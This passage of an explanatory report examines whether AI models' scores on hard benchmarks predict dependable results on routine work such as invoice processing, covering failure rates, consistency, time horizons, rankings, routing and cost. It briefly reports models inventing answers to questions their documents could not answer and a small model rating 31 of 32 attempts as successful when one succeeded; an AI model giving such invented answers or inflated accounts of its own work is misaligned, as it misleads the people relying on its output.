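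Slips lower accuracy more in long tasks because the model has more chances to make them. When Malek and colleagues asked models to count how often several words appeared in a paragraph, o1 was almost perfect on short paragraphs but fell below 40% on much longer ones, even though the task was no harder to understand. A company can reduce this risk by splitting a long job into parts and checking each one, but this would not fix errors caused by an overlearned pattern.

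### How often do current models fail easy tasks?

The Python and JavaScript results from Sharma and Chopra are the best evidence here that leading models no longer fail easy tasks of a familiar kind. They sorted the 80 problems into four levels of difficulty before testing any model, so they didn't choose problems because models had failed them. The easiest level includes adding two integers, and the hardest includes finding the longest increasing sequence in a list of numbers. A program had to match the expected output exactly on all six tests.

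GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in both languages, while Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B solved 79 in each. All four failures were at the two harder levels, so none of the 320 programs the models wrote for the 40 easy and medium problems failed. This is quite different from what Zhou and colleagues found in older models.

But the 80 problems are textbook exercises that models have probably seen many times, and they are too few to rule out a failure rate that would matter to a business. A model that fails one in 30 such problems would still have about a 7% chance of solving all 80. A perfect score shows only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate on similar problems is below about 3.7%.

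Newer models have done well on work closer to what companies need. Signal65, a commercial testing firm, found that Claude Fable 5.1 completed 276 of 280 jobs as an agent, a failure rate of 1.4%. The firm also asked questions that the supplied documents couldn't answer, where the right response is to say so. Claude Fable 5.1 invented an answer 0.7% of the time, compared with 7.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An invented answer could put a made-up total on an invoice, so it's worrying that two leading models invented answers so often.

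Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models on 21 programming tasks in Rails, a toolkit for building websites. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs but failed one task every time. If every task had three runs, that task accounts for three of the five failures, and the model failed two of 60 runs, or about 3%, on tasks it solved at least once. Those two failures may be slips, but the tasks aren't necessarily easy, and neither this test nor Signal65's is a random sample of ordinary work.

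The best current models probably fail well under 1% of tasks that are short, clearly stated and familiar. In January 2025, o1 failed 0.5% of the text questions in the platinum benchmarks, and models have improved a lot since. The failure rate must be higher in ordinary use, which includes unclear requests. Vendrow and colleagues had to discard about one text question in ten, even though the questions came from published benchmarks.

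"Well under 1%" is still too vague for a department that handles 10,000 invoices a month, because a failure rate of 0.5% would mean 50 wrong invoices and a rate of 0.05% would mean five. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than one task in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 representative tasks with no failures. The platinum benchmarks are just large enough for that, but they contain no invoices, so they don't represent this department's work.

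## Do better scores on hard tasks bring more dependable results on repeated tasks?

A mathematician who needs one correct proof can run a model twenty times and keep an attempt that works, but a clerk with twenty invoices needs the model to get every one right. If the model reads each invoice correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it has about a two-in-three chance of getting all twenty right. With two hundred invoices, the chance is below 2%. To have a 50% chance of getting all two hundred right, the model would need to read each one correctly about 99.65% of the time.

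### At least one success, or all of them

Researchers have a measure for each of these needs. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If a model succeeds on a single attempt with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts and the chance that all k succeed are both p when k is 1. The gap between them widens as k grows. At p = 90%, ten independent attempts will almost certainly include a success, but all ten succeed only 35% of the time.

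Researchers average these figures over all the tasks in a suite, so the results depend on how a model's successes are spread across those tasks. Each model in the following table succeeds in half of all its attempts.

| How the model succeeds | pass@6 | pass^6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time on every task | 98.4% | 1.6% |
| Always on a third of tasks, never on a third, 50% of the time on the rest | 66.1% | 33.9% |
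| Always on half the tasks, never on the other half | 50% | 50% |

The middle row resembles the results of a real model, GPT-5. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, runs each model six times on every task in a collection of mostly software work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

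Someone who needs only one success should prefer the model in the top row. The model in the bottom row is better for a job repeated every week, because the user can find out which half of the tasks the model can do and give it only those.

However, pass^k describes repeated attempts at the same task, and twenty invoices are twenty different tasks. If we draw six different tasks at random, all three models have the same 1.6% chance of completing all six. The average success rate is therefore the relevant measure for varied work, while pass^k is relevant for a task that recurs in the same form. Invoices fall between these cases because many come from the same few suppliers.

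### Fifteen models, five runs each

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models are more dependable as well as more accurate. They used 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over about 24 months. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

The models did 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. They also did 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent deals with an airline's customers, changes their bookings and issues refunds. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but 24 were left out because other researchers had found errors in them.

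Rabanser and colleagues had each model attempt every task five times. They turned off the deliberate randomness in how a model chooses its words where they could. Small variations remained, for example from rounding in the hardware and from how busy the servers were.

They measured outcome consistency as the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is now the share of the five attempts that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five attempts succeed or all five fail. It scores 0.36 if one attempt differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. An agent that approves the same refund request three times and denies it twice would therefore score close to zero on that task.

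All the models had low outcome consistency, often failing tasks they had solved on another attempt. Even the latest models didn't reliably improve on both benchmarks. Rabanser and colleagues also calculated an overall reliability score, which combines consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and how well a model predicts its own failures. This score rose only slightly over the 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The gains may have been larger on τ-bench partly because its tasks are more structured, which leaves fewer ways to go wrong.

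Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more between runs. The consistency formula may be another reason, because it scores consistent failure as highly as consistent success.

| Success rate on every task | (2p − 1)² | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.001% |
| 50% | 0 | 3.1% |
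| 90% | 0.64 | 59% |

A model that improves from 10% to 50% loses all its consistency by this measure, though nobody would want the old model back. (The table uses true success rates. With only five runs, chance makes the measured consistency somewhat higher, at 0.2 on average for a model whose true rate is 50%.)

The same arithmetic may explain the results by difficulty. GAIA sorts its tasks into three levels, from simple lookups to work that requires several tools. As difficulty increased, consistency usually either rose steadily or fell steadily, depending on the model, rather than being lowest on the middle level as might be expected. This would happen if weak models had mixed results on easy tasks and nearly always failed hard ones, while strong models nearly always solved easy tasks and had mixed results on hard ones. If so, low consistency on a difficult suite doesn't imply low consistency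 on routine tasks.

The small rise in the overall score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of that score. Other parts measure things a billing department may not care about, such as whether an agent takes the same steps in the same order and uses similar amounts of computing each time. Two of the three robustness measures, which test how well agents handle random tool failures and changes in data format, had little room to improve because most models were already close to the maximum.

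### Knowing when the answer is wrong

Newer models did make clear progress in calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 80% confidence on each of a hundred tasks, it should get about 80 right. Claude models did especially well on this.

But good calibration doesn't necessarily help anyone find the errors. A model that gets 90% of invoices right and reports 90% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't show which invoices to check. They would help only if they were higher for correct results than for incorrect ones. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models had generally improved at making this distinction on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest were worse than earlier ones.

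The latest models also committed far fewer rule violations on τ-bench. Another AI model checked the full record of each conversation for violations, such as changing a booking without checking the customer's identity. For all the models, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover a narrow range of work, and that they tested each with a single agent program. The τ-bench results come from only 26 tasks, so each task accounts for nearly 4% of the total. The study also predates the strongest models of late 2026. It provides good evidence that accuracy and consistency can improve at different rates, but little evidence of how often a current model would fail on a simple, recurring job.

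### Would a capable enough model be reliable anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues point out that two models with the same accuracy can fail differently. One may always fail the same tasks, so a developer can find the cause or keep those tasks away from the model, while the other may fail on different tasks each time. They accept that making models more capable would solve this problem if it led to perfect accuracy, because a model that always succeeded would also be perfectly consistent. But current models are far from perfect on realistic tests, they reply, and researchers keep making tests harder as models improve.

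The point about harder tests matters less for routine work, because invoices don't get harder when models improve. A model could eventually become so good at them that consistency is no longer a separate concern. Until then, the pattern of errors matters even at high accuracy. If a model gets 50 of 10,000 invoices wrong and all 50 come from one supplier with an unusual layout, the department could have a person handle that supplier. If the errors are scattered at random, someone would have to check every invoice to find them.

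Greater capability also can't make up for missing information. Majumdar (2026) argues mathematically in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* that every task has a reliability ceiling, which depends on how much the input can reduce uncertainty about the right output. Extra context can raise the ceiling, except where the right answer is a matter of taste. If a request doesn't specify which of three Annas the user means, even the best model has to look for clues in the calendar or ask. A legible invoice already contains its total, so the argument that capability will bring reliability is strongest for clear tasks like reading that total.

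### The same request in different words

Rabanser and colleagues found that many models were still sensitive to rewording, though the latest generally did somewhat better. Dong, Zhang and colleagues studied this in more detail with simple writing requests in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025). They started from IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum of 400 words for a blog post about how to sleep well.

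Dong and colleagues expanded each prompt into a set of ten "cousin prompts". Some cousins ask for the same thing in different words. Others add a compatible requirement, such as a blank line between paragraphs. Others change the original requirement slightly, for instance to around 450 words. A model passes a set only if it satisfies the original type of requirement in all ten prompts. They call this measure reliable@10. It tests ten similar prompts once each, whereas pass^10 repeats one prompt ten times.

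GPT-5 scored 95.9% on the original prompts. Its reliable@10 score was about 78%, a relative drop of 18.3%, and was the best of the 46 models tested. This means GPT-5 failed at least one prompt in more than a fifth of the sets of ten similar prompts.

Much of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass ten prompts instead of one. A model that passed each prompt 95.9% of the time, with independent errors, would pass all ten only 66% of the time. GPT-5 did better than that, which suggests that its failures were concentrated in certain sets rather than spread evenly. Some of the drop also comes from cousins that are harder than the originals, not just worded differently. For example, writing around 450 words is harder than writing at least 400.

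Better models were more dependable on this test. The drop was 54.7% for a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, three times the drop for GPT-5. But accuracy on single prompts didn't perfectly predict dependability. Google's Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th on the original prompts and 7th on reliable@10.

A small change to a prompt can make a model fail even when the meaning stays almost the same. In a preliminary experiment, Dong and colleagues varied the word limit in 48 prompts in steps of ten words. Changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make Qwen3-8B, a small open model, fail on many of them. Testing only one prompt per task would not have revealed this.

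The most effective remedy they tried was to generate several responses and reject the bad ones. With this method, a model with only 4 billion parameters outperformed the strongest open model they had tested. This works well for a word count, which is easy to check, but a wrong invoice total that looks plausible is harder to detect.

### Do the remaining errors repeat?

Whether another attempt helps depends on whether the model makes the same mistake again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided models' errors into a systematic part, called bias, and a random part, called variance:

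error = bias² + variance

They define error-incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance. In the simplest version, for a task a model passes with probability p, the error is 1 − p, the bias term is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). If a model passes each of ten tasks 90% of the time, nine-tenths of its error comes from variance. If it always passes nine of them and always fails the tenth, its accuracy is still 90%, but none of its error comes from variance.

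Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They generally sampled at least 30 responses to each question and used a version of the formula based on the probabilities of the answer options. They used how long the largest model reasoned about each question as a measure of difficulty, since accuracy was lower on questions that needed more reasoning. Larger models made fewer errors overall, and errors fell fastest with model size on the hardest questions. On easy questions, the share of remaining errors that were systematic grew with model size. On the hardest questions, the random share stayed about the same or rose, but this trend was noisy.

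If the same happens in routine work, running a better model several times and taking the most common answer will correct a smaller share of its remaining errors. In a separate experiment on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Hägele and colleagues averaged the answers from several runs of OpenAI's o4-mini. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of runs, but the bias didn't change.

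Label errors could explain part of the trend on easy questions, since they count as systematic errors and make up a larger share of the total as a model makes fewer random errors. The models were also fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and multiple-choice questions are unlike most office tasks. The study is a good reason to check whether errors repeat, but not enough to assume that they do.

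Longer reasoning was more clearly linked to random errors. Hägele and colleagues split the responses to each GPQA question at the median reasoning length. Errors were more random in the longer group, although average accuracy was similar. It may therefore be worth rerunning a routine request if the model's reasoning was unusually long.

### From 50% to 80%, and why not 99%

METR's tests can be used to directly compare what a model can sometimes do with what it usually does. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that a model completes half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, at which the model should succeed four times out of five. Both horizons are human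 working times, and the model is usually much faster.

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, gives METR's figures for two OpenAI models.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |

Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cuts GPT-5's horizon by more than four-fifths. GPT-5's 50% horizon is about 1.5 times o3's, but its 80% horizon is only 1.25 times o3's. Across many models, however, METR finds that the two horizons have grown at very similar rates. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* infers that the ratio between them is roughly constant. If so, models that can do longer tasks have also become more dependable on shorter ones, but requiring 80% success still shortens the horizon by about the same proportion.

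Newer models have far longer horizons. According to Metavert, METR estimates that time horizons have doubled about every 129 days since 2023. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours at 50% success, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks hard enough to challenge the model. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities models need for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. Published horizons at 80% success are harder to find for the newest models, and Metavert notes that METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't include one. If the ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons were the same for Claude Opus 4.6 as for GPT-5, its 80% horizon would be a little over two hours, but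 this is only a guess.

An 80% horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's tests with ones inferred from AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough, because Naam estimated the METR side from an index of other benchmarks, and impossible tasks in the companies' data would make their horizons look too short. Still, a gap this large is a reason not to apply METR's horizons directly to messier jobs.

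It is tempting to extend the curve to the success rates that routine work needs. METR's curve has the form

P / (1 − P) = (h / t)^β

where P is the chance of success, h is the 50% horizon, t is the length of the task and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two published horizons imply that β is about 0.81, which gives the other rows of this table.

| Required success rate | Length of task for GPT-5 |
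|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 95% | just under 4 minutes |
| 99% | 29 seconds |
| 99.9% | under 2 seconds |

These last figures are not credible. They would mean that GPT-5 couldn't reach a 99% success rate on any task that takes a person a full minute, yet the older o1 got 99.5% of the platinum questions right, and many of those probably take a person more than a minute.

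Small errors in the published horizons produce large errors in the 99% horizons calculated from them. If GPT-5's 80% horizon were 20 minutes instead of 25, its calculated 99% horizon would be 14 seconds, and if it were 30 minutes, 54 seconds. The uncertainty in the real measurements is at least this large. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), 80% horizons are more sensitive than 50% horizons to which tasks are included, and uncertainty about how long tasks take probably makes the 80% horizons too low.

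The shape of the curve may also be wrong for short tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. METR's curve implies that GPT-5 fails about 22% of 30-minute tasks but only 3% of two-minute ones. If these tasks are almost equally difficult, the real difference in failure rates should be much smaller.

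METR's curve approaches 100% success as tasks get shorter, so it doesn't account for slips that happen however short the task is. A model that slips on 2% of even the shortest tasks never reaches 99% success, so it has no 99% horizon. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because an accurate estimate would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

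## Do hard suites rank models in the order that suits routine work?

Someone choosing between two models to process invoices may only need to know which one fails less often. A hard suite could rank the models correctly even if its scores greatly understate how well they do routine work, because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how models rank on each pair of benchmarks in a group of about 15. The median rank correlation is 0.73, where 1 means the same order on both benchmarks and 0 means no relation. Even for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, the median is 0.68.

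Researchers often find that a single number for each model, called a general factor, accounts for much of the variation in benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that this factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five older benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports about half for a more varied collection. SimpleBench, whose questions were meant to be easy for people, has nearly as much weight in Epoch AI's factor as the graduate-level questions in GPQA Diamond, so the factor isn't only about academic knowledge. Researchers still disagree about the number of factors, and the *ADELE technical blog* cites earlier work that found three.

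Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. One underlying ability may govern tasks that look unrelated, or developers may be working separately on every ability customers want, so all the scores rise together. In the second case, a model with a high mathematics score would be good at invoices only if its developer had also worked on something like invoices. A weaker pattern in the scores, which sets Anthropic's Claude models apart, is slight evidence for the second explanation. Claude models did better at operating a computer than their general level would suggest, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics.

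### Epoch AI's common scale

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used the general factor to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They adapted the two-parameter formula from item response theory to predict a model's average score on a whole benchmark instead of its chance of getting one item right. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks, so the formula can compare two models that were never tested on the same one. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, an old common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. On this scale, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

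The formula fits well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71% on those with more than 25. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images.

The formula also predicts scores on easy benchmarks, such as 93% on WinoGrande for GPT-5 and 85% for GPT-4o. But these predictions aren't precise enough to compare strong models. According to Ho and colleagues, the top ten models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of each other, which would separate them by little more than one percentage point on WinoGrande. The paper also suggests that o1 and o3 would both ace the test, although their capabilities imply scores of only 91% and 92%. The scale was built to track progress over years, and its main formula doesn't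 account for slips.

Easy benchmarks also have very little recent data. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single capability score with four abilities, one of which covers older question-answering benchmarks. The eight benchmarks that define this ability most purely have no results for frontier models or for any model released after mid-2024. A current model's standing on easy tests is therefore a guess based mostly on harder tests, which is the inference a buyer would want to check. The four abilities predict missing scores much better than one does, but only 6% of the possible scores exist, and the calculation settled on a single set of four only after the researchers added assumptions, such as that new releases tend to improve on old ones.

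### Close rivals

A high correlation between benchmarks across many models may mostly show that new models beat old ones. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark, while a buyer usually compares a few recent ones.

Suppose 12 models take two tests. The bottom eight rank the same on both, but the top four rank in reverse order. The squared differences in rank add up to 20, so the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 20 / (12 × 143), or 0.93. Despite this high correlation, a buyer who picks the top model on one test gets the model that ranks fourth on the other.

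Reasoning tests can rank the same models in quite different orders. Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ranked 14 open models on four reasoning tests and found correlations between pairs of rankings from 0.29 to 0.78, with a median of 0.34. The grade-school problems of GSM8K put the models in a similar order to a set of logic-grid puzzles (0.78) but a quite different order from a test of written proofs (0.30). With only 14 models, these estimates are rough, but they suggest that how well a hard test agrees with an easier one depends a lot on which hard test it is.

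Two models with similar overall scores can also succeed on different tasks. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), seven models each attempted 100 difficult software engineering tasks five times. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a gap too small to establish which was better. Their scores on individual tasks had a correlation of only 0.42. On 14 tasks they differed by at least 40 points, with Claude Opus 5.5 ahead on eight and GPT-6 Astra on six. Luck explains little of this, because each task score is an average of five runs, and scores varied much less between runs than between tasks.

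This doesn't mean the two models would differ as much on invoices. The correlation would probably be higher if the suite included easy tasks, since both models would pass most of them. But the models differ in ways that a total score doesn't show. Claude Opus 5.5 got full marks in at least one of five runs on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra got full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with nine for Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra was also faster, with a median run of 36 minutes compared with 80. Someone who can check several attempts might prefer Claude Opus 5.5, and someone who needs the first attempt to be right might prefer GPT-6 Astra.

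Hard suites also sometimes rank models differently from each other. Vrdoljak and colleagues point out that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranks third of the seven models on DeepSWE, another set of original engineering tasks, but sixth on their own suite. If a model's rank differs this much between two hard coding suites, neither suite is likely to predict precisely how it ranks on office work.

### Do small models catch up on easier work?

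Small models cost less to run, so it matters whether they trail large models by less on easier tasks. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compares models that have 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion, on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and on TBLite, an easier set of similar tasks.

| | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks classed as easy | 40 of 100 | 4 of 89 |
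| Success rate of Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 31.5% |
| Success rate of GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 62.3% |
| Gap | 17.7 points | 30.8 points |
| Failures of Tmax-9B for each failure of GLM-5.2 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

The models rank in the same order on both suites. The gap in percentage points is much smaller on the easier suite, but Tmax-9B still fails nearly twice as often as GLM-5.2 there.

Extra attempts help the small model. With 32 attempts at each TBLite task, Tmax-9B solved 84% at least once and GLM-5.2 solved 92%. But extra attempts are useful only if the successful one can be identified, and small models are worse at this. Both models also chose from the same 32 attempts at each task by Qwen3.5-9B, another small model. GLM-5.2 picked a successful attempt on 64.6% of tasks and Tmax-9B on 55.4%, while a perfect judge would have reached 85%. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded once in 32 tries but rated 31 of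 its attempts as successful.

Even TBLite is harder than most of what people ask. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) gave half a million real chat prompts from WildChat and half a million reasoning questions to models that can run on a local computer. GPT-OSS-120B, the best of these models, answered 64.9% of the reasoning questions correctly. On the chat prompts, an AI judge rated its response at least as good as that of Qwen3-235B, a leading open model, 88.9% of the time. For office and administrative prompts, the figure was 88.5%, but GPT-OSS-120B correctly answered only 44.8% of the graduate-level questions that the researchers also classed as office and administrative.

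So a local model can look weak on hard questions and still satisfy most chat users. However, a tie doesn't mean either response was correct, and even a second response from Qwen3-235B would probably lose some comparisons with its first. Nearly half the chat prompts were about arts, entertainment and media, and only 1.4% were office work. The study's headline figure of 88.7% is higher than any buyer should expect from one model, because it is based on the best of more than 20 models for each question, chosen after the results were known. The models date from 2025, and both small and large ones have improved since.

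### What a buyer could lose

Buyers need to know the cost of a completed job, which the price per token predicts poorly because models write very different numbers of tokens. On one of the tests that Kaiser and colleagues used, o4-mini scored 76% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 2.3 times as many tokens.

Suppose a department processes 10,000 invoices a month. The model that scores highest on a hard suite costs 5p per invoice, and another model costs 0.5p. These prices and the failure rates in the table are invented.

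| Failure rates on invoices | Cost of each error | Monthly total, leader | Monthly total, cheaper model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader 0.2%, cheaper model 0.5% | £10 | £700 | £550 |
| Leader 0.2%, cheaper model 0.5% | £100 | £2,500 | £5,050 |
| Leader 0.5%, cheaper model 0.2% | £10 | £1,000 | £250 |
| Leader 0.5%, cheaper model 0.2% | £100 | £5,500 | £2,050 |

If the leader also fails less often on invoices, it is worth the extra money once an error costs more than £15, which is the 4.5p price difference divided by the difference in failure rates, 0.3 percentage points. If it fails more often, the department pays more for worse results and, when errors are expensive, loses £3,450 a month. The price difference alone would cost it at most £450 a month. When errors are expensive, misjudging which model fails more often is therefore a much bigger risk than overpaying for tokens.

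The department could also use both models. A router is a program that sends each request to one of several models, usually by predicting which ones can handle it. If the router sends a share h of requests to the expensive model, and that model costs r times as much as the cheap one, the saving compared with always using the expensive model is

saving = (1 − h)(1 − 1/r)

If the expensive model costs ten times as much as the cheap one, the saving is 81% when one request in ten needs the expensive model and 54% when four in ten do. If it costs twice as much, the saving is 45% when one request in ten needs it. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) likewise predicts the largest savings where few requests are hard and the price ratio is large. Many routine workloads meet both conditions.

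Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a router dividing a day's 80 million requests among four small local models and Qwen3-235B. A perfect router cut costs by 74%, and one that made the right choice 80% of the time cut them by 59%. But they assumed that every misrouted request would go to the large model, so the router's mistakes cost money without making the answers worse. A real router will sometimes send a hard request to a small model without detecting the mistake.

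Tests of real routers have been less encouraging. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the best router matched GPT-5's accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost, but several others did worse than using GPT-5 for everything. A commercial router scored about a quarter lower than GPT-5, though it chose from a different set of models. *LLMRouterBench* left out saturated benchmarks, so the savings could be larger on routine work, where cheap models succeed more often. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) estimates that perfect routing could match the best single model at 85% lower cost, but this is an upper limit, because it requires knowing in advance which model will succeed.

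Routers also can't do much about slips, which happen even on requests that look easy.

### Overthinking

Hard suites reward long reasoning, which can be wasteful on simple requests. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and the user pays for those tokens and waits for them. Researchers call long reasoning "overthinking" when the question needs little or none.

*Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2025) introduces S1-Bench, a set of 422 very simple questions in English and Chinese. The 28 reasoning models tested wrote, on average, 13.8 times as much as small conventional models. Qwen3-8B, which can run with or without reasoning, was almost perfect in both modes, but it wrote about 91 tokens per answer without reasoning and 658 with it.

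Most of the larger reasoning models got more than 99% of the questions right, but some small ones did much worse. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 81.5%, and Nemotron-8B scored 79.8%. In some cases a model reached the right answer, then changed it after too much checking. Another small model, s1.1-7B, scored 88.6%, but nearly all its failures were responses without a properly separated final answer, which an accounts program that expects a total would also reject.

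However, the comparison is biased against reasoning models. Zhang and colleagues kept a question only if each of four small conventional models answered it correctly in all 30 attempts. Those models score 100% by design, so a reasoning model can at best equal them.

*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used a different set of simple questions, such as how many centimetres long a one-metre steel rod is. Most reasoning models generated more than 1,300 thinking tokens per question. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that this thinking often brings no improvement, but every model in the following table was more accurate with reasoning than without it.

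| Model | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Reasoning tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.0% | 93.8% | 1,519 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.9% | 98.1% | 1,588 |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.9% | 98.3% | 1,632 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4% | 99.3% | 706 |

With the gain of 1.9 points, Claude Sonnet 4's failure rate fell by almost three-quarters, from 2.6% to 0.7%. Over a thousand questions, the model would use about 706,000 reasoning tokens to avoid 19 errors, or about 37,000 tokens per error. At an illustrative price of £10 per million tokens, each avoided error would cost 37p, which would be well worth paying for invoices but not for casual questions.

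The benchmark's main measure for simple questions gives the opposite impression. It counts a correct answer only if the model stayed under a token limit, and averages the results over limits up to 1,000 tokens. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4 scores 97.4 without reasoning and 71.3 with it. A buyer should judge accuracy and cost separately, because the right balance between them depends on how serious an error would be.

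Developers have since reduced the problem. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about chip design, describes the effort settings that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now offer, which let users limit how much a model reasons. The strongest models also adjust their reasoning by themselves. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive versions of the puzzles websites use to block bots. GPT-6 Astra reasoned 2.3 times as long on the hardest quarter of the tasks as on the easiest, and Claude Opus 5.5 reasoned 1.8 times as long. But the ratio was at most 1.07 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max. Kimi K3 used about 24,000 reasoning tokens per attempt and succeeded 32% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra used 319 and did far better.

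The gap between models can also depend on their effort settings. Vrdoljak and colleagues ran their Anthropic and OpenAI models at maximum effort, which makes sense for difficult engineering, but a company might choose a low setting for processing invoices. At their lowest settings, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 29.6% on the *TuringSpace* puzzles and GPT-6 Sol scored 28.8%. At their highest settings, they scored 74.4% and 52.8%. Someone who saw only the high-effort results would wrongly expect a large gap at low effort too.

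### When to trust the order

A hard-suite ranking is most useful when the models' scores are far apart and the suite tests work similar to the routine work. GLM-5.2 beat Tmax-9B on both sets of terminal tasks, and a buyer could reasonably expect it to do so on simpler ones too. The ranking is also a sensible way to make a shortlist, since a model that is weak across many benchmarks is unlikely to be the best at office work.

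A hard suite is a poor way to choose between the models on that shortlist. Vrdoljak and colleagues advise against reading much into gaps of less than about five points on their 100 tasks, even for the kind of engineering those tasks measure. A buyer with invoices to process would learn more by running the shortlisted models on old invoices with known totals, at the effort setting the department intends to use, and recording each job's errors, cost and time.

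## Are models better or worse at ordinary work than hard suites suggest?

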